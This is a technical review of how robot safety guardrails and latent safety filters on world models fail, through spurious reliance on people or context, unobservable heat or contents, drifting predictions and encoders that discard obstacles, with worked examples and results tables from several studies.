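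Real photographs of fish gave similar results. In pairs showing the same species, the similarity depended on the people holding the fish and hardly at all on the fish. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, relied on faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied more on bodies. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute SimCLR and Barlow Twins' reliance on people to their training, which takes two random crops of a photograph and trains the encoder to give them similar latents. If a person is in the middle of the photograph, both crops will often include part of that person, so the encoder can match the crops just by recognising the person.

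Relevance propagation divides up a score differently depending on the rules it uses, so its attributions need to be checked against actual behaviour. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the latents to tell 16 kinds of fish apart. They then retested the classifiers on only the photographs with people in them, rebalancing the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the fish.

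| Encoder | All fish photographs | Only photographs with people | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 3.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 7.5 |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 2.7 |
| trained with class labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 2.0 |

Some of the drop may occur because a fish in somebody's hands is harder to identify, rather than because the encoders rely on people. Even the encoder trained with class labels lost 2 points. If those 2 points measure the extra difficulty, subtracting them leaves 5.5 points for Barlow Twins, 1.6 for SimCLR and 0.7 for CLIP. The evidence of reliance on people is therefore strong for Barlow Twins and fairly weak for the other two.

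In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers avoided this problem by pasting a text logo onto photographs of trucks. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% for the classifier on CLIP but stayed at 80.2% for the one on Barlow Twins. The trucks were the same before and after, so the logo must have caused the fall.

A probe for people would probably do very well on all of these encoders. When Kauffmann and colleagues plotted the latents of the fish photographs, the photographs with people in them lay close together for every encoder. But a latent in which people are easy to find can still lead to a bad guardrail.

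Suppose engineers train a cost head for a knife-holding kitchen robot on frames they have labelled dangerous or safe. Most of the dangerous frames show a person and most of the safe ones show an empty kitchen, so the head can get most of them right by returning 1 whenever a person is in view. If somebody stands at the counter throughout every plan, and each plan has n predicted latents, the guardrail adds λn to the cost of every plan, including the one that moves the knife through the person's hand. This doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, so the robot acts as if it had no guardrail. The cost uses the person's presence, but it also has to use the distance between the person and the knife.

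### Moving objects to new backgrounds

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring how much a detector depends on surroundings when the object itself stays the same, which neither Tempe nor the fish photographs show. It starts with 4,952 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and tests five object detectors.

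In the most relevant test, they took 1,079 images with a single labelled object, cut the object out and pasted it onto 30 new backgrounds. They chose backgrounds in which a detector had found no objects. To order the backgrounds from unusual to typical, they measured how often each kind of object appears in each kind of place:

NPMI(o, p) = log[ P(o, p) / (P(o) P(p)) ] / (−log P(o, p))

P(o, p) is the share of images that show place p and contain object o, P(o) is the share that contain o, and P(p) is the share that show p. The result ranges from −1 to 1. It is −1 for an object and a place that never occur together, and 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance would predict. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

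On the new backgrounds, the number of missed objects rose by 90% for the least affected detector, Deformable DETR, and by 227% for the most affected, Faster R-CNN. These increases are relative, so a detector that used to miss 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a rise of 227%. False alarms fell by between 33% and 61%, which is partly to be expected because the backgrounds contain nothing to detect.

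Lowering the confidence a detector needs before it reports an object recovers only some of the misses. A related test changed the background around one object in images that contained several. On the least typical fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects for which the detector proposed any suitable box fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Many of the missed objects therefore had no suitable box that a lower threshold could recover.

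Pasted objects can look artificial, and the detectors might be reacting to that. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending the objects in, from plain pasting to heavy smoothing, and found the same pattern each time. In unaltered COCO photographs, detectors also missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth of object and place pairs than in the middle fifth. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or more hidden, so this result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the results from the pasted images, where the object stays almost the same.

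Oddly, the detectors also did worse in the most typical places than in the middle range. The paper suggests that they learn very specific expectations about lighting, scale and position, which a pasted object violates. This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the main result.

People are one of the 30 kinds of object in the single-object test, but the published scores pool all 30, so the rise of 90% to 227% is not specific to people. Detectors may depend less on context for people than for giraffes, for example, because people appear in so many kinds of scene, but confirming this would require a separate score for people.

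Training on images with swapped backgrounds helps somewhat. The researchers retrained one detector, YOLO26M, on COCO plus about 11,000 such images. On ordinary photographs it then missed 17.7% fewer objects than a version retrained on COCO alone. On swapped backgrounds, however, most of the accuracy loss remained. Average accuracy rose only from 34.6% to 38.5% of each version's accuracy on ordinary images. The test backgrounds came from different scenes than the training backgrounds, so the detector couldn't succeed by remembering them.

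### A test set that separates people from places

To tell whether a probe or a guardrail cost responds to people or to the places where they usually are, an engineer needs images in which people and places vary independently. Every place in the test set should appear both with and without people, in about equal numbers and under the same light. Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, crosses birds with backgrounds in a similar way. In the earlier set of 1,000 robot frames, all the useful evidence came from the 50 that broke the usual pattern of occupied workshops and empty corridors.

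Some further groups are needed, because a probe can ignore the place and still rely on something other than a person:

| Group | Correct answer | A likely cause of errors |
|---|---|---|
| person in an unusual place | person | reliance on the place |
| usual place with nobody in it | no person | reliance on the place |
| mannequin | no person | reliance on a human outline |
| poster of a person | no person | reliance on faces or clothing, without depth |
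| person partly behind a crate | person | need for a whole body or a visible face |
| person pushing a bicycle or carrying a large box | person | reliance on a typical outline |

Mistaking a person for a mannequin is far worse than the reverse, so the two errors shouldn't count equally. A guardrail that treats mannequins as people may be preferable, since engineers can then test the robot with dummies before anybody stands in front of it. The mannequin group is meant to show which cue the guardrail cost depends on, and a failure on it may not need fixing.

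The training and test sets should have no places in common. If both contain frames of the same workshop, a probe can learn what that workshop looks like when empty and predict "person" whenever something has changed. It would score well on that workshop but could fail in a different building. Several frames from one video also provide much less information than the same number of separate scenes, since they show almost the same thing.

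An overall average can hide a group with a much higher error rate. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using latents from a medical version of CLIP. It wrongly reported the disease in 14% of the X-rays from patients without it. Those X-rays came from two collections, and all the false positives were in one of them, where the rate was 40%. The classifier relied heavily on text and other markings on the X-rays, which differed between collections.

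Each group also has to be large enough. Even if a probe detects all 25 people in an unusual place, its true miss rate could be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 independent images and no misses, the limit is about 1%. Crossing many factors at once quickly increases the number of images needed, because five yes/no factors, such as darkness and protective clothing, already make 32 groups. It is more practical to cross human presence with each factor in turn and add combinations that raise a particular concern, such as a person with a bicycle at night.

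If a probe detects people poorly, retraining it on images of each place with and without people helps to show whether the latent lacks the information. If the retrained probe detects people in new buildings, the latent did contain the information, and the first probe had learned to use the place instead.

The useful measure for the guardrail cost is how much it rises in each group when a person enters the scene, ideally on pairs of images that differ only in whether the person is present. Where filming such pairs is impractical, image editing can produce them. In another of their tests, Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects within a photograph and filled the gap with an inpainting network. The same method could remove a person. The filled patch may affect the cost, so the test also needs images in which the network has filled a patch of similar size where nobody was standing.

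### When context is good evidence

There is a good case for letting a detector use an object's surroundings. In *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) argue that context makes detection more accurate, especially when an object is small, blurred or partly hidden. In one of their examples, a keyboard is hard to recognise in isolation but easy to identify on a desk in front of a monitor. They also say that objects are harder to detect outside their usual context.

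Probability theory gives a way to say how much context should count:

odds of a person given the view = odds of a person in such a place × strength of the visual evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the view is if a person is there than if nobody is. In the robot's 1,000 frames, people appear in 95% of the workshop frames and 5% of the corridor frames, so the odds of a person are 19 to 1 in the workshop and 1 to 19 in the corridor. If the robot glimpses what may be a boot behind a crate, and the evidence has a strength of 10, the probability of a person is 99.5% in the workshop and 34% in the corridor, and it is reasonable for these to differ. If the person steps into full view and the strength rises to 10,000, the probability in the corridor is 99.8%, so the place hardly matters.

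So using context is legitimate if its influence fades as the view gets clearer. This can be checked with a crossed test set by comparing the cost across places, separately for hidden people and people in plain view. If the cost still depends on the place when a person is in plain view, this defence of using context fails.

The defence also fails if the odds come from unrepresentative data. Suppose the robot's engineers recorded the corridor at weekends and found a person in one frame in 1,000. The same glimpse of a boot would then imply only a 1% probability that a person is there. If the guardrail penalty in the earlier delivery example is 30 times that probability, the corridor plan would cost 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 and a clearly empty detour would cost 6, so the robot would take the corridor. With the weekday figure of 34%, the corridor plan would cost about 12.3, and the robot would take the detour.

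If an engineer tries to avoid this by letting context raise the cost but never lower it, the robot can end up driving towards a person. Suppose the workshop always counts as 95% likely to contain a person, even when it is plainly empty. The detour then costs 6 + 28.5 = 34.5, while the corridor with a person in full view costs 2 + 30 = 32, so the robot takes the corridor. A clear view of an empty room therefore has to be able to lower the cost.

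A detector receives whatever scene is in front of the camera, but a planner selects low-cost actions, and those actions can change the scene. If the cost depends on seeing a workshop, the robot can lower it by turning its camera towards a blank wall, even though the person beside it is in as much danger as before.

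## A cooking robot that cannot see heat or foresee a spill

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, found another case in which keeping a danger out of view lowers the predicted risk. Their simulated car starts at rest on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats and burns, but the colour images show the burn only after the car has left the plate.

A latent safety filter trained on these images kept the car on the plate. The filter's fallback is always the action with the highest V. Its failure classifier could recognise a burnt car only when the car was off the plate, so V was lower for driving away than for staying. Another filter, trained on both these images and infrared ones, drove the car off the plate before it burned.

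Testing the classifier on recorded data would have given little warning. On randomly driven trajectories, the colour-only model mistook only about 5% of the unsafe states for safe ones. But the fallback policy picks the actions that score best, including those whose scores are mistakenly high.

### Wax on a hotplate

The hardware version of this test used a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from overheating. The training data were 180 trajectories in which a person steered the arm up and down. An infrared camera on the arm's wrist recorded the wax, and the team labelled it too hot whenever its average brightness in those images exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to about 77°C. In the colour images, the main clue was that part of the wax had usually melted by the time it was too hot.

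During the trials, the robot's task policy held the pan over the hotplate, so the filter had to override it and lift the pan. The filter with both cameras did so in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter did so in 3 of 20.

The colour-only filter overrode the task policy, on average before the wax reached the limit, but its fallback action usually left the pan where it was. A guardrail cost can fail in the same way. If the cost rises as the wax heats up but is the same whether the robot lifts the pan or leaves it, the cost won't lead the planner to lift the pan.

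Kim and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't need an infrared camera on the deployed robot. They gave another world model only colour images as input but trained it to reconstruct the infrared images too.

| Input during the trials | Images reconstructed in training | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness of the wax at intervention (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
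| colour and infrared | colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| colour | colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The 95% confidence intervals are wide because each filter had only 20 trials, but the interval for the original colour-only filter (4% to 39%) doesn't overlap with the interval for the other two (80% to 100%). The remedy still requires infrared data for training. It also makes the robot intervene earlier and at more variable temperatures than it does with infrared input, so the robot will sometimes take the pan off the heat unnecessarily.

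### Base rates and information

Kim and colleagues wanted a way to predict such failures before deployment. They froze the part of the world model that encodes single images and trained a linear probe on its output to tell whether the wax was too hot. The probe was 87.0% accurate with colour images.

Accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common each label is. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by scoring the two classes separately and averaging:

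balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsafe frames recognised + share of safe frames recognised)

A probe that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the colour probe scored 62.6%. It would get both of its scores if, for example, 145 of 1,000 frames were unsafe and it correctly labelled 41 of those and 829 of the 855 safe frames. It would then be right on 870 frames but miss 104 of the 145 unsafe ones. Calling every frame safe would be 85.5% accurate.

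The team's preferred measure is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the image X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the average of −log₂ P(Y), and depends only on the base rate. H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the image is known. Calculating it would require the true probability P(Y|X) for every image, which nobody has, but the probe supplies an estimate Q(Y|X). The probe's cross-entropy, C, is its average logarithmic loss, and it splits into two parts:

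C = −E[log₂ Q(Y|X)] = −E[log₂ P(Y|X)] + E[log₂ (P(Y|X) / Q(Y|X))]

Here −E[log₂ P(Y|X)] is H(Y|X). The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. So C is at least as large as H(Y|X), and therefore

I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − C

Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the probe demonstrably removes. With 145 unsafe frames in 1,000, H(Y) is 0.60 bits. A probe that assigns every frame a 14.5% probability of being unsafe also has a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits, so its bound is zero, despite its 85.5% accuracy. The normalised bound was 0.221 for the colour images, 0.801 for infrared and 0.853 for both together. (Overconfident probabilities raise C and weaken the bound, so the team first rescaled the probe's outputs on separate trajectories.)

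A high value of this bound proves that the information is there, but a low value may only mean that the probe is poor. Agent D's latent, whose two numbers differ exactly when a person is present, is an extreme case. A linear probe trained on cross-entropy can do no better there than give every frame a 50% probability. C and H(Y) are then both 1 bit, so the bound is zero even though the latent completely determines the label.

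A low score for the colour images could mean that they contain little evidence of heat, that the probe is too weak to find it, or that the encoder discarded something the camera recorded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* examines this last kind of loss in a navigating robot. The high infrared score is only weak evidence that the probe was strong enough, because heat appears in an infrared image simply as brightness. The test set also had only four trajectories.

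The repaired world model is a further reason for caution, because its encoder scored only 0.15 on the same measure, yet its filter lifted the pan every time. Kim and colleagues point out that extra training targets can't add information to a colour image. They suggest that the model learned how actions affect heat by reconstructing infrared, but their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a better latent state. The world model also combines images over time, so its latent could depend on how long the pan has been on the hotplate, which a probe on single images would miss. The low score was a good reason to test the robot, but not to reject the repaired filter.

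### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the wax task, the camera provides too little information about the present. A later version of the paper, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, adds a task in which the camera clearly shows a spill but gives too little information to predict one. A robot tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. Spilled rice is plainly visible on the table, and the probe score for colour images is 0.962, where 1 is perfect. But before the spill, a full bottle looks the same as an empty one. Another version of the world model also gets input from a touch sensor in the gripper.

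The robot's task policy proposes actions in chunks of 16. The world model predicts the latents that would follow, and a failure classifier estimates the probability of a spill from each latent. When the team had the policy tilt a full bottle 50 times, the colour-only model often failed to predict the spill, and it gave many of the spill-causing chunks a lower spill probability than the model with touch did.

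A better probe or a larger cost head would not solve this. If half the bottles in the training data were full and all of them looked alike, the best forecast from a single picture would be 50% for every bottle. The robot would need to feel the bottle's weight or remember somebody filling it.

The average results on 16-step predictions barely show the problem. These are the outcomes as shares of all test predictions:

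| Input | Safe, predicted safe | Spill, predicted safe | Safe, predicted spill | Spill, predicted spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 75.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 23.2% |
| colour and touch | 75.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

The colour-only model is right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%. But when the two disagree, which must be in around 1% of cases, the model with touch is right 74.7% of the time and the colour-only model 25.3%. The averages probably include many easy predictions, such as those that start long before the pour or after rice is on the table. A fairer test of foresight uses only predictions that start before the spill, with bottles that look the same but have different contents.

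The remedy for this task was a stricter threshold. The team used conformal calibration on the 50 recorded spills to set each model's threshold so that the filter would accept only about 12% of such chunks. The colour-only filter then had to reject any chunk with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow anything below 24%.

In new trials, both filters let the robot spill from 7 of 50 full bottles. With empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 pours and the colour-only filter allowed 9. The stricter threshold reduced the colour-only filter's spills to the same level, but it also stopped 82% of the harmless pours. Increasing the weight λ on a guardrail cost would involve a similar trade-off, since it makes a planner more cautious without helping it distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

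### Testing probes on predicted latents

The probe in the rice task scored high on encoded images, but a guardrail cost takes predicted latents as input, so engineers have to test a probe on those too.

The test needs only recorded trajectories. An engineer encodes the image at time t, feeds the next k recorded actions to the world model and applies the probe to the predicted latent. The correct label is what the recording shows at time t + k. For comparison, the engineer also applies the probe to the encoded image from t + k. The engineer repeats the test for every k that the planner uses.

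Suppose a probe that detects people is 95% accurate on encoded images but 70% accurate on latents predicted ten steps ahead. The predicted latents may no longer encode the person, or they may just differ from the latents on which the probe was trained. Training a new probe on predicted latents helps distinguish these cases. If accuracy recovers, the cost head should probably be trained on predicted latents too.

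Some recent designs do this already. The rice task's failure classifier learned from imagined trajectories, but this evidently couldn't make up for the missing information about the bottle. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) adds to LeWorldModel a small network that estimates whether the agent can reach a goal in the time left. The network learns from both encoded and predicted latents because the planner will apply it to predicted ones. The full method raised success on a navigation task with a wall from 52.8% to 83.6%, but it also trains the world model on longer predictions, which may account for much of the gain.

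The label has to come from the recording because a predicted latent can be easy to decode and still be wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trained a decoder to turn the latents of a hierarchical version of LeWorldModel back into images. Images from predicted latents were only moderately worse than those from encoded ones and still showed the agent's position, yet the planner often failed. The paper reasonably concludes that a complete loss of visual information was unlikely to be the main cause of these failures. But a clear predicted image of an empty corridor doesn't help a guardrail if somebody will be standing there.

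Recordings are also limited to the results of actions somebody took. A planner compares many alternatives, so its cost depends on whether the world model correctly predicts how their results differ. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this with a simulated running robot called Cheetah. From the same starting state, Vakalis ran different action sequences in both the simulator and the world model, and used a linear probe to read the robot's speed five steps later.

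The audit has three stages. It first checks that the probe can read the current speed from encoded images, then that the probe can detect the real effect of the actions in images from the simulator. Finally, it compares the world model's predicted effect with the real one. Without the first two checks, a bad result in the third stage might be caused by the probe. The scores are R² values. A perfect prediction scores 1, and in the comparison of effects, predicting that the actions make no difference scores 0.

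| World models tested on Cheetah | Real effect of actions | Predicted effect of actions |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, 3 training runs | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, 5 training runs | about 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |

All eight models passed the check on current speed, with scores of about 0.6 for LeWorldModel. But LeWorldModel's predicted effects were far less accurate than assuming no effect at all. The error was in the part of the latent change that the speed probe reads. The full predicted change pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89.

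For example, suppose an action changes a latent by (10, 1), the model predicts a change of (10, −2), and the guardrail cost depends only on the second number. The cosine between the two changes is 0.96, but the predicted cost moves in the wrong direction and by twice the true amount.

This severe result may not be typical. PreJEPA, which predicts the latents of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, mostly predicted too little effect rather than a wrong one. On another task, in which a robot finger spins an object, only one of three LeWorldModel runs scored below zero. The probe was also fairly weak at estimating the real effects for LeWorldModel on Cheetah. In every model that passed the earlier checks, though, predicted latents gave worse estimates than images of the real outcome. Vakalis doesn't claim that this made any planner fail.

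### Errors in imagined futures

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) sorts such errors by where they arise. The encoder can misrepresent the scene from the start, for instance by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from the training data. The world model can ignore the action, or its predictions can drift into impossible events over several steps. Hansen and Wang detect ignored actions by shuffling the actions among examples and checking whether the prediction error rises. If the error hardly rises, a guardrail cost will be nearly the same for every plan.

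They found these errors mostly in situations with little training data, which is a problem for safety because accidents are rarely recorded in large numbers. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of the danger zones. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the imagined car jumped to a safe place instead. Any probe or cost head that read this prediction correctly would then label the car safe, even though the prediction was false.

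To fix this, they train several networks to predict the next latent and count strong disagreement among the networks as a failure in itself. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, failures fell from 41% with no filter to 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with theirs. Timeouts rose from 1% to 8% of attempts.

Disagreement can only reveal errors that the networks don't share. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) followed the predictions of Dreamer-type world models for 50 steps on four simulated tasks. Even when predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement soon fell to ordinary levels while the error in the robot's predicted position grew. This was apparently because the predicted latents drifted towards familiar regions, though the evidence is mainly visual. The models also overestimated rewards.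 If most of a robot's training data are safe, a similar drift could make its guardrail cost too low.

Vakalis found that disagreement among PreJEPA models tracked prediction error well when actions resembled those of a trained policy (rank correlation 0.68), but not when actions were random (0.03). A planner that searches widely will try many unusual actions.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the errors that the robot can observe as it moves. At every step their filter measures the distance between the latent it predicted and the latent of the image that actually arrives:

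eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

Recent errors set a radius r, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then replaces V at the next predicted latent with the lowest V it can find within that radius:

V̄(ẑₜ₊₁) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ r

When predictions are accurate, r is small and the filter rarely interferes. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed when that was the signal used instead.

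They also tested the method on a robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, using replays of recorded throws. When the camera images arrived late, the method prevented twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, and more of its simulated runs ended unfinished when the world model was inaccurate.

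The filter compares predictions with encoded camera images, so it can only correct errors that affect those images. In the wax task, the pan may look exactly as the world model predicted even as the wax goes past its limit. The measured error would then stay small.

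## A maze robot whose filter cannot see the block

In the wax task, the camera recorded too little about the danger. An encoder can also discard a danger that is clearly visible in the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Johannes Mootz, Mani Amani and Reza Akhavian, gives a simulated example in which a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal.

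The maze has seven free cells, and in each episode a block fills one of them at random. The encoder receives the current and previous camera images, 64 by 64 pixels each, along with the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show where the block is. Each action is five pushes on the ball. A latent safety filter checks every action in advance, and if it refuses one, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. In 3,000 recorded episodes of 60 random actions each, 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

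### Three places for the safety labels

One design puts a classifier on the planner's own 192-dimensional latent. The world model learns, without safety labels, to predict the next latent and to infer, from the latents at the start and end of a sequence, which pushes the ball received in between. It then stays frozen while the classifier learns to tell hazards from safe actions.

Another design adds the safety labels to the world model's training, so that mistakes about hazards also change the encoder. The last design leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. This safety encoder's latent has only 20 numbers, 16 from the images and 4 for the ball's position and velocity.

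The researchers trained the same small classifier on each of the three latents. The classifier takes the latent and the proposed action and returns a danger score, and the filter rejects any action whose score reaches a threshold. The planner used the original world model throughout.

### States that share a latent

If two states share a latent, each filter, like a guardrail cost, must either accept an action in both or refuse it in both. If the action is hazardous in one state and safe in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them, however large its classifier is. A separate encoder can tell the two states apart if their camera images differ, but it can't recover what the camera never recorded, such as the infrared light that Kim and colleagues' colour camera missed.

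A monitor that watches for prediction errors doesn't help either, because it too works with latents and actions. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows this with a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres either side of its centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and speed. The pole's motion depends only on its own state and the force on the cart, so a world model can predict this latent perfectly. In two simulated runs, the pole starts at the same angle, but one cart starts at rest in the centre and the other starts 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards. The latents and prediction errors are identical throughout, yet one cart leaves the track after 9 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

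In the maze, the encoder probably dropped the block because of how it was trained. The world model follows *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a JEPA can minimise its prediction loss while discarding information that a controller needs. The paper's remedy is to train the model to work out the pushes as well. For linear systems, it shows that perfect performance on this task forces the encoder to keep everything that actions can change within a few steps. No action moves the block, so this training does little to make the encoder keep it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

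Related encoders can have the opposite fault and keep too much. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) found that a planner using DINOv2's latents often failed in a similar maze when the background changed, because the latents contained so much irrelevant scenery. It is therefore hard to tell what an encoder has kept without testing it.

### Counting the overlap

Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so Mootz, Amani and Akhavian group similar latents and similar actions into cells instead of counting the states that share a latent. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

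Suppose 10 safe actions and 5 hazards fall into three cells. Cell P contains 6 safe actions, cell Q contains 3 safe actions and 1 hazard, and cell R contains 1 safe action and 4 hazards. Four of the 10 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid all the hazards only by refusing everything in Q and R, including those 4 safe actions. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no recorded hazard.

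If the hazard in Q is there only because the encoder dropped the block, an encoder that keeps the block might place that hazard in R instead. Q would then be entirely safe, and the overlap would fall to 10%.

With 100 groups of latents and 9 groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent, 94–96% for the latent trained with safety labels and 44–46% for the safety encoder. These figures depend on cell size. With 200 groups of latents, the planner's overlap fell to 84–86%, and if every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing latents at the same resolution. Even then it can be misleading. The clustering method tends to divide a latent along whatever varies most in it, so a latent could contain the block's position in a few small numbers and still have a high overlap.

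A trained classifier can also distinguish between actions within a cell, so it doesn't have to refuse as many safe actions as the overlap suggests.

### A guarantee about the average hazard

The researchers used conformal calibration to choose the threshold for the danger score. They took one hazard from each of 598 episodes that neither the encoders nor the classifiers had trained on, and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest of these hazards' scores.

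A new hazard from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8%, just under the chosen limit of 2%. This holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier gives some hazards low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

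The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey of the method, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. The true rate for one particular set of 598 hazards will usually be between about 1% and 3%, according to a formula they give. They also point out that no method can guarantee the rate for each individual input without further assumptions.

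The average also combines different kinds of hazard, which obscured a serious weakness here. In the table, a block hazard is one where the action would have been safe without the block.

| Latent the filter uses | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner's latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| world model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
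| separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters come close to the 2% limit, and the small excesses are within sampling error. But the filter on the planner's latent accepts block hazards more than eight times as often as hazards in general. If 100 of every 1,000 hazards involve the block, it accepts about 15 of those and only about 3 of the other 900. Its overall rate stays near 2% because it correctly rejects so many wall hazards.

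If one kind of hazard makes up a share π of all hazards, a limit of δ allows the filter to accept up to δ/π of that kind. At a limit of 2%, a filter could accept 20% of a kind that makes up 10% of hazards. If 2% of a robot's recorded hazards involve people, the filter could also accept all of those hazards and still satisfy the guarantee.

The same problem occurs in medicine. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. In 57 of 68 comparisons, the ranges from a standard conformal method contained the highest-risk group's true values less often than the target rate.

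One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. At a limit of 2%, this requires at least 49 hazards per group, and with exactly 49 the threshold is the lowest score, so a single odd example can determine it. Separate calibration also would not let the maze filter detect the block. The filter could catch more block hazards only by refusing more actions wherever a block might be.

The last column of the table shows that the form of the information matters too. When the same classifier received the full state of the simulation, including the block's coordinates, it refused 25.9% of safe actions. The safety encoder's latent can't contain more relevant information than the full state, yet the filter that used it refused only 16.1%. The encoder apparently put the information in a form that a small classifier could use more easily.

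### Six hundred pairs of scenes

To test whether each filter responds to the block, the researchers built pairs of scenes in the simulator. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and proposed action, and differ only in the block's position. They simulated each combination with the block in two cells and kept the cases in which the action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. They also required that braking immediately would avoid a collision in both scenes, so that refusing the action was always safe. This left 1,794 candidates, from which they drew 600 at random.

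A filter separates a pair if it refuses the hazard and accepts the safe action. The two members of a pair differ only in the block, so any difference in the filter's decisions must come from the block.

| Latent the filter uses | Typical distance between the two latents | Pairs in one cell | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner's latent | 0.000012 | 100% | 0% |
| world model trained with safety labels | 0.011 | 98% | 10% |
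| separate safety encoder | 0.88 | 9% | 86% |

Each distance is a median, divided by the median distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. Moving the block changes the safety encoder's latent almost as much as switching to a different hazard scene does, but it barely changes the planner's latent. The classifier's danger score never differed by more than 0.00016 between the two scenes in a pair, and the filter made the same decision for both every time.

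That filter refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. The refusals in the safe scenes show that it was responding to something other than the block, presumably the ball's position and speed. With the hazard scenes alone, its refusal of 484 out of 600 hazards (81%) could be mistaken for an imperfect ability to detect the block.

The world model trained with safety labels is a less clear case. Its latents differ slightly within a pair, and its filter separates some of the pairs. A different classifier might use that difference better. Giving the safety labels more weight in training might also enlarge it, but the published comparison uses only one weight.

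### Collisions with the planner running

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. The table's figures for goals reached and for stopping short cover only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
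| full state of the simulation | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| world model trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The filter on the planner's latent cuts collisions with the block from 11% to 3% of episodes, even though it responds to the block in none of the 600 pairs. It does this by stopping the ball so often that most episodes end before it reaches the goal. Collision rates alone don't show which filter detects the block, because the difference between 3% and 1% is only a few episodes.

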